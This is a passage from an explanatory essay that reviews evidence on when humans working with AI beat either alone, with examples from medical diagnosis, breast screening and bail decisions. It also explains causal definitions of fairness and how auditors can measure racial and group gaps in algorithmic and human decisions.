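The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks that involved creating content looked more promising. The results also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who do a task better than the AI may also be better at recognising when to ignore it.

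Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* summarised the review as showing that AI alone was more effective than teams at making decisions. This slightly overstates the result, because the review compared teams with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI, and sometimes that was the human.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the same research and argues that most of the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. People who find out the right answer after each case can learn when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Human–AI combinations did relatively better in studies that provided this feedback, which bail judges don't get for the defendants they jail.

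### Doctors with language models

Medical trials since then have mostly tested general-purpose language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let half use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% with instructions the researchers had carefully prepared.

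A better way of combining the clinician's and the model's judgements can close much of that gap. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025), the clinician and the model assessed each case independently, and the model then wrote a comparison of the two opinions. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using ordinary references. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either assisted group.

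Goh and colleagues found something similar in a 2025 trial of decisions about treatment and care. The roughly 46 doctors who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

In Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues trained 58 doctors to use a language model, then let half of them use GPT-4o on a set of diagnoses. Those doctors scored about 71%, and the others about 43%. The model alone scored even higher on average, but the doctors who used it did better than the model in 31% of cases.

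Assistance often helps doctors, sometimes a great deal, but these trials don't show that assisted doctors beat the model alone on average. The pattern also appears outside medicine. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. People with AI did not become more accurate than the AI alone in any of them.

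But somebody had already examined the patients in these written cases and picked out the facts that mattered, so doctors had no side information and the model didn't have to get the facts from a frightened or forgetful patient. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that can matter. Given complete descriptions of medical problems, language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Members of the public using the same models on the same problems named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without the models. Some users left out important details, and others didn't take up the models' good suggestions.

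### Trials with real patients

The strongest medical evidence for combining people and software comes from breast screening with specialised software rather than a language model. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the usual check by two radiologists or screening with AI. The software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

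Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual method, and cut the number of scan readings by 44% without significantly increasing false alarms. Finding more cancers might only mean finding harmless ones, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, enough to show that AI screening was no worse. The trial supports removing one of the two radiologists from most scans. It doesn't show whether both could be removed, because it had no group in which software cleared scans alone.

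In Nairobi, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to clinics run by Penda Health, where GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients of clinicians with and without the tool didn't differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better.

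Advice may change many individual decisions even when it has no clear average effect. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* compared the radiation doses doctors chose before and after they saw an AI recommendation. The doctors changed 57% of their decisions for lung cancer and 47% for liver cancer, but the overall shift was not significant in most tests. The AI could have improved many decisions and worsened just as many.

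All the language models in these trials date from 2023 or 2024. Current models would probably score higher on their own, but it would take new trials to find out whether doctors who use them improve as much.

### Why the results differ

An algorithm beat the judges in the New York simulation and lost to a judge in the Dane County trial, but the two studies tested very different software. New York's algorithm learned complicated patterns from hundreds of thousands of cases, while Dane County's tool adds up points for nine facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that measured how well six pretrial tools rank people. Given one person who went on to misbehave and one who didn't, these tools gave the first person the higher score about 64–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

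The New York researchers could hold the number of people in jail constant, whereas the Dane County study tested the tool's recommendations as they stood. Some of the needless bail the tool recommended therefore reflects where the county set the line between release and bail. A county could move that line without changing how the tool ranks people, though the tool might still rank them badly.

The value of human involvement also depends on what people can find out. Dane County's judge held a hearing, and a doctor in a clinic can ask another question, but the doctors in the diagnostic trials had only the same text as the model. By Zhang and Bareinboim's theorem, a person with no extra information can't improve on the best possible system. The trials are therefore a fair test of how well doctors reason from a file, but they probably understate the value of a doctor who meets the patient.

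*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* gives other reasons to be careful with laboratory results. Researchers often simulate the AI with a preset accuracy, although real systems tend to make some of the same mistakes as people. Many participants also face low stakes, need little expertise and use the AI only briefly.

### What short trials miss

The doctors in Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial had an hour to work on their cases, but a hospital might use such software for ten years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, over half of them in medicine. Only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes with continued use of the software.

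They separate four effects on the outcome of a decision:

- **Immediate:** getting advice for the first time, compared with never having had it.
- **Habituation:** getting advice after long use, compared with getting it for the first time.
- **Overall:** getting advice every time, compared with never having had it. This equals the immediate effect plus habituation.
- **Skilling:** losing the advice after long use, compared with never having had it.

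Suppose advice at first raises a doctor's accuracy from 80% to 85%, but after a year of relying on it she is right only 78% of the time. A one-day trial would show a gain of five percentage points, although the lasting effect is a loss of two. Her accuracy could also rise over time if she learns which warnings to ignore.

A longer trial can still mislead if the same person sees advice in some cases and not in others, as in Dane County. If a year of advice cut the doctor's unaided accuracy from 80% to 75%, and she now scored 80% with advice, comparing her cases with and without advice would show a five-point benefit. But this would only reflect her loss of skill, since even with advice she would be no more accurate than before the software arrived. Wang and Baiocchi report that an earlier analysis of the Dane County data found no sign that advice in one case affected later ones, though the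 researchers who ran it acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising the decision-makers instead of the cases. Some decision-makers get advice throughout the trial, some never get it, some start getting it at different dates during the trial, and the rest lose it at different dates. Comparing these groups at any point gives all four effects. A hospital system with hundreds of doctors could do this, but a county with only a few bail judges couldn't form the groups.

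## What causal reasoning can guarantee about fairness

A trial can show that decisions improved on average even if they treat one group worse. Comparing groups directly, for example by counting how many men and women an employer hires, can reveal a gap but not how it arose, and the law treats some causes differently from others. In the United States, it is generally illegal for an employer to treat someone worse because of race or sex, but a neutral rule that happens to harm one group may be legal if the employer can justify it. Causal definitions of fairness therefore distinguish gaps by how they arise.

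Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, discuss admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to get in. In their simplified model, the admissions staff pay no attention to sex. Half of the women and 70% of the men apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants. The rest apply to arts departments, which admit 10%. So 45% of women and 59% of men get in, which accounts for the whole gap. The same gap could also arise if both sexes chose the same departments and the staff preferred men. The admission rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, however many applicants there are.

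### Three routes to a gap

In 2018 Zhang and Bareinboim defined three effects that together make up a gap between groups:

- **Direct:** the decision-maker responds to the group itself, with everything else about the person unchanged.
- **Indirect:** belonging to the group changes something else, such as income or choice of department, which then changes the decision.
- **Spurious:** the group goes together with something that affects the decision but that the group didn't cause. Software used by courts in Broward County, Florida, classed non-white people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people. Some of that gap could be due to age, if the non-white defendants happened to be younger.

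For a lender choosing between applicants from groups A and B, let *Y*(*g*, *h*) be 1 if an applicant would get a loan when the lender treats her as a member of group *g* and her income is what it would have been in group *h*, and 0 otherwise. The gap in approval rates is then the sum of

direct: E[*Y*(A, A) − *Y*(B, A) | A]

indirect: E[*Y*(B, A) − *Y*(B, B) | A]

spurious: E[*Y*(B, B) | A] − E[*Y*(B, B) | B]

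where the letter after the bar is the applicant's actual group. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) gives a version of this sum and notes that each effect is zero if the corresponding route doesn't exist.

### A lender and its reviewer

Suppose a lender's software looks only at income, and nothing else links the groups to its decisions:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with high income | 70% | 40% |
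| Approved, if income is high | 80% | 80% |
| Approved, if income is low | 30% | 30% |
| Approved overall | 65% | 50% |

The whole 15-point gap is indirect. An applicant from B has the same chance as an applicant from A with the same income, but fewer applicants from B have high incomes.

The lender then adds a human reviewer, who lowers B's approval rate by five points at each income level. B's overall rate falls to 45%, and the gap grows to 20 points, of which five are direct and 15 indirect. Removing the reviewer would eliminate the direct effect but leave the difference in income between the groups.

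If the reviewer instead raised B's approvals by 15 points at each income level, both groups would have an approval rate of 65%. Comparing the overall rates would show no difference, even though the reviewer treated people with the same income differently according to their group. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a system to equalise overall rates is almost never enough to control the separate effects.

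The split between direct and indirect effects can also depend on which group's incomes are used as the baseline. Suppose the reviewer lowers approval rates by 10 points, but only for high-income applicants from B. The gap is now 19 points. With A's incomes as the baseline, the direct effect is 7 points and the indirect effect is 12. With B's incomes, the direct effect is 4 points and the indirect effect is 15. Both calculations are correct, so an auditor has to say which baseline she used.

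The method can measure how much of the gap comes through income, but it can't determine whether that part of the gap is unfair. A lender can argue that people with higher incomes are more likely to repay. A critic can reply that B's incomes are lower because employers discriminated against its members, and that the lender is passing on the harm.

American courts have faced similar questions. The Duke Power Company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which kept out most Black employees. In 1971 the Supreme Court held the requirement illegal because a diploma had little to do with how well people did the work. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) uses the term "business necessity set" for the routes that somebody has accepted as justified, and requires the effect through every other route to be zero. The lender without a reviewer passes if income is in the set and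 fails if it isn't.

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, is stricter. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write it as

E[*D*(*a*′) | *X*] = E[*D* | *X*]

where *D* is the decision, *X* is everything on file, including the person's group, and *D*(*a*′) is the decision if the person had belonged to group *a*′. Among people with identical files, the share approved must stay the same if we imagine them in another group, along with everything that would have followed from belonging to it. The lender's software fails this test even though it ignores the group, because some low-income applicants from B would have had high incomes in A.

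Path-specific fairness is a compromise that lets a trait such as race affect a decision through some causal paths but not others. A college might let race affect admission through an applicant's preparation, but not through whether they could afford coaching for the entrance test.

### How the guarantee fails

An analyst can calculate the direct and indirect effects of group on the lender's decisions from ordinary records if no hidden factor connects group, income and decision, and if both groups include people at each income level. The direct effect is then the gap in approval rates between the two groups at the same income, averaged over incomes.

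This analysis can be wrong if the records leave out even one relevant fact. Suppose the reviewer ignores group but marks down applicants under 25, and the analyst's records don't include age. At each income level, 20% of B's applicants are under 25 and none of A's are. If being under 25 lowers the chance of approval by 25 percentage points, B's approval rate will be five points lower than A's at each income level. The biased reviewer produced the same figures, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that this reviewer discriminates by group, when the effect of group is spurious and the gap comes from age. If B's applicants were older and the reviewer favoured older people, leaving out age could hide real discrimination.

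A wrong causal diagram can also mislead. An arrow from one factor to another means that the first may affect the second, so leaving out an arrow is the stronger claim. Plečko and Bareinboim's standard diagram sorts other facts about a person into those that group membership, such as race, may affect and those that it doesn't. They give zip code as an example of the second kind, but if banks once refused mortgages to Black families in certain districts, race affected where people live. Moving zip code to the first kind would reclassify part of the gap from spurious to indirect without any change in the data.

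When the assumptions are too weak to determine a single value, an analyst may still be able to calculate a range. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) takes this approach to fairness measures.

Checking for fairness is partly easier when a system decides alone, because an auditor can run the program twice on the same file, changing only the person's group, and see whether the decision changes. She can't do this with a human reviewer who remembers the file. But rerunning the program doesn't show why the groups have different incomes, so a system can pass this test and still reproduce a gap that many people would call unfair.

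### Equally risky defendants

Nilforoshan and colleagues distinguish definitions of fairness based on hypothetical changes to a person's group from those based on hypothetical changes to the decision. For bail, the second kind requires that white and Black defendants who would behave the same way after release are equally likely to be released.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, found a way to estimate the answer without knowing how each jailed defendant would have behaved. They used 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, which 268 judges had decided. "Misconduct" here means missing court or being arrested for a new crime. The method works like this:

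1. For each judge, calculate what share of white defendants she released and what share of those committed misconduct. Do the same for Black defendants.
2. Plot the misconduct rates against the release rates. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' study, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.
3. Extend the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. Her misconduct rate estimates the risk among all defendants of that race.
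4. Repeat this for the share of released defendants who committed misconduct *and* whom the algorithm would have released.
5. Use these averages to work out how often the algorithm would release defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

The algorithm resembles the one Kleinberg and colleagues built for the city, and race isn't among its inputs. The researchers set it to release 73% of defendants, as the judges did. The first two rows of this table are their estimates, and the others follow from their published figures:

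| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and algorithm would release | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
| Release rate among those who wouldn't | about 85% | about 83% |

Averaged over defendants who would commit misconduct and those who would not, the algorithm would release white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than equally risky Black defendants, which is about three-quarters of its overall racial gap of 10.4 points. Most of this difference comes from defendants who would commit misconduct, the only group in which it is statistically clear. By this measure, then, the algorithm's main fault is that it treats risky white defendants more leniently than risky Black ones.

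*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) applied the same idea to the judges. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants, after adjusting for the court and the time of the case. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 4.2 points. At least 87% of judges treated equally risky white and Black defendants differently. The gap was larger among stricter judges and smaller among new ones.

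Comparing defendants with similar criminal records would have reduced the judges' 4.2-point gap to 3.5 points, but such a comparison can hide discrimination. If police arrest Black people more readily, a Black defendant may have a longer record than an equally risky white one. Adjusting for the record would then make a harsher decision look justified.

The estimates depend on extending the trend correctly, because some judges release 85% of defendants or more but none releases everyone. In the longer working paper, also called *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) tried two other ways of drawing the trend, which raised the algorithm's gap to 8.0 and 8.6 points. Using only released defendants would have lowered the gap by 1.2 points, so selective labels mattered less here than one might fear. The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only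 by releasing or jailing people.

The measure takes the risk of arrest as given. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, two people who behave identically can have different chances of being arrested again, and the measure will count them as unequally risky. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination elsewhere may produce differences in risk, but they deliberately measure only the discrimination that the bail decision adds.

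Another reasonable standard is that a release recommendation should mean the same level of risk for everyone. By that standard, the algorithm could instead be considered slightly too lenient towards Black defendants. The published figures imply that, among the people it would release, about 29% of white and 31% of Black defendants would commit misconduct. When groups differ in average risk and predictions are imperfect, a system generally can't satisfy both standards, and causal inference doesn't determine which one a court should prefer.

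### Removing the gap from a score

The reason leaving race out of an algorithm doesn't remove the gap is easiest to see in a score that adds up weighted facts. Let Γ be how much more common a fact is among Black defendants than among equally risky white ones, and let β be its weight in the score. The difference in average score between the two groups is then

Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + …

with one term for each fact. If an earlier felony conviction is ten percentage points more common among Black defendants than among equally risky white ones, and adds 20 points to the score, it contributes two points to the difference.

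*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses this to remove the difference before building the score. It estimates Γ for each fact and subtracts it from the value recorded for Black defendants. The manuscript (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) reports that a conventional score built from 12 facts was 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for equally risky white ones. The corrected score had no such gap, and its average squared error was 12.1% lower.

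The two improvements, which they call a "free lunch", have separate causes. Correcting for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants reduced the error by about 12.5% and barely changed the racial gap. Removing the gap then increased the error slightly. That small loss of accuracy is well worth accepting to remove the gap, but the corrected score uses race explicitly, which American law may treat as discrimination even when the aim is to prevent it.

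### Can race or sex be a cause?

Definitions of fairness that rely on hypothetically changing a person's group face an old objection, which the statistician Paul Holland summed up in 1986 as "no causation without manipulation". A doctor can give or withhold a drug, but nobody can assign a person a different race at birth. It is also unclear what the change would include, such as whether a Black defendant who "had been white" would have had the same parents or grown up on the same street.

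Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a deeper version of this objection in 2020. Causal diagrams treat sex as separate from its consequences, such as choice of department. But if being a woman in a particular society partly consists of facing certain expectations about what to study, we can't change a person's sex while holding those expectations fixed. We then couldn't clearly separate the direct effects of sex from the indirect ones.

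One reply is to change what the decision-maker perceives. Researchers have sent employers invented job applications that differ only in whether the name sounds Black or white. Anyone can carry out this manipulation, and it measures a direct effect, but not how race affected a real applicant's schooling. Arnold and colleagues also point out that it isn't feasible when a judge meets the defendant face to face.

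Arnold and colleagues' measure mostly avoids the problem. It compares actual white and Black defendants, and the only hypothetical change is whether a judge releases them, which is something judges can change. Holland's objection is therefore serious for counterfactual fairness but much less so for the bail estimates.

### Rules that leave everyone worse off

Nilforoshan and colleagues ask what would happen if an institution followed the causal definitions of fairness. They consider a college that wants to admit students who will graduate and may also value a diverse class. They prove that, for almost every possible population, most of the definitions they studied lead to an admissions policy that produces fewer graduates and less diversity than some other policy would. Everyone who shares the college's aims would prefer that other policy, however much weight they give to diversity.

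In the lending example, counterfactual fairness can have an even stranger result. Each group has high-income and low-income applicants, which makes four kinds of applicant. Suppose that within each kind, some people would have had high incomes if they had belonged to the other group, and others would have had low incomes.

1. Take the kind of applicant with the best chance of a loan, say high-income members of A, with 80%.
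2. If they had been in B, some would have had high incomes and some low. The rule requires their average chance to be 80% in that case too.
3. Nobody's chance is above 80%, so both kinds of applicant in B must have exactly that chance.
4. Low-income members of A would therefore have had an 80% chance in B, whatever their income there, so they must have an 80% chance in A.

Every applicant now has the same chance of getting a loan, so the lender is running a lottery. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants and the lender can afford 100 loans. On average, the lottery gives 50 loans to B and 55 to people with high incomes. The lender could instead approve 49 high-income applicants from A, and 40 high-income and 11 low-income applicants from B. That would give 51 loans to B and 89 to people with high incomes. B would get more loans than under the lottery, and the lender would make more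 profit if high-income borrowers repay more often.

"Everyone" here means everyone choosing a policy with those aims. A low-income applicant from A who would have won the lottery is better off under it. Some people also think that treating individuals differently because of their group wrongs them, regardless of the totals. The alternative policy does this by accepting low-income applicants from B while refusing high-income ones from A, and a real lender might not be allowed to adopt it.

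The need for a lottery also depends on forbidding the income route. If the lender forbids only the direct route, people with the same income must have the same chance of a loan, which the lender's software already ensures. There are other exceptions. For example, if changing groups always shifted a person's income by the same fixed amount, the lender could satisfy counterfactual fairness by setting income cut-offs that differ by that amount.

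Nilforoshan and colleagues prove something similar for a common statistical rule that requires equal error rates, so the broader result isn't unique to causal definitions. Their results are a strong reason not to require every policy to satisfy a causal definition exactly. An auditor can still use one to find out where a gap comes from, and a lender that learned of its reviewer's five-point effect would have good reason to act on it.

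### Whether removing the human reduces discrimination

New York's judges had a racial gap of 4.2 points between equally risky defendants, and replacing them with the algorithm would have nearly doubled it, to 7.9 points, at the same release rate. A simpler algorithm, modelled on a widely used bail tool, had a gap of 6.7 points. But Kleinberg and colleagues could hold the jail's racial make-up constant with almost no increase in missed court dates, and the 2025 method removes almost all of the gap in risk scores. The court's choice of algorithm, and of what the algorithm should equalise, could matter more for racial gaps than whether a judge stays.

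Recent trials in Dane County and Utah, analysed in 2025 and 2026, can't show how racial gaps would change if the judge were removed, because they randomised only the tool's advice. In Dane County, the tool made clearly more mistakes than the judge about which non-white defendants would commit new crimes, and its advice had no measurable effect on racial fairness.

Studies of people working with algorithms, in courts and elsewhere, have found mixed effects on racial gaps, according to Arnold and colleagues' 2024 manuscript. This may be partly because overrides can widen or narrow them. In the lending example, a reviewer who marks B down widens the gap, while one who notices that B's low-income applicants are better risks than they look might narrow it. In Angelova and colleagues' bail study, the few judges whose overrides beat the algorithm improved both fairness and accuracy.

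A court could also correct its judges instead of removing them. Arnold and colleagues simulated quotas that would make each judge release equally risky white and Black defendants at the same rate. Quotas for only the most discriminatory judges cut the average gap in release rates by 36%, and quotas for every judge almost eliminated it. Judges might resist such quotas, and the law might forbid them because they too depend explicitly on race.

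### What an auditor could certify

When software decides alone, an auditor can certify that changing only the recorded group didn't change the decision in any case she tested. If the program never receives the group, this result is guaranteed. Passing this test doesn't show that the software is fair, because New York's algorithm would have passed it too.

If cases are assigned to decision-makers at random and some of them are lenient, she can also certify an estimate of the gap between equally risky people. For the New York algorithm, the estimate would be 7.9 points, give or take about 1.4 for sampling error, provided that the trend among lenient judges continues as assumed. Most lenders and employers would have to start assigning cases at random.

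An auditor who splits a gap between groups into causal routes can certify the result only together with the causal diagram behind it. Somebody with authority should sign a list of the routes the organisation considers acceptable, so that a rejected applicant or a regulator can challenge the choice. No audit can certify that a particular applicant would have received the same decision had she belonged to another group, if belonging to that group would also have changed her income.

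A human reviewer is harder to test than a program, but if the reviewer works from written files, the auditor can remove or change the details that reveal an applicant's group in a random share of cases. The auditor would need about 1,100 files showing each group to have a good chance of detecting the lender's five-point effect among high-income applicants, and would also have to stop the altered files from affecting anyone's loan.
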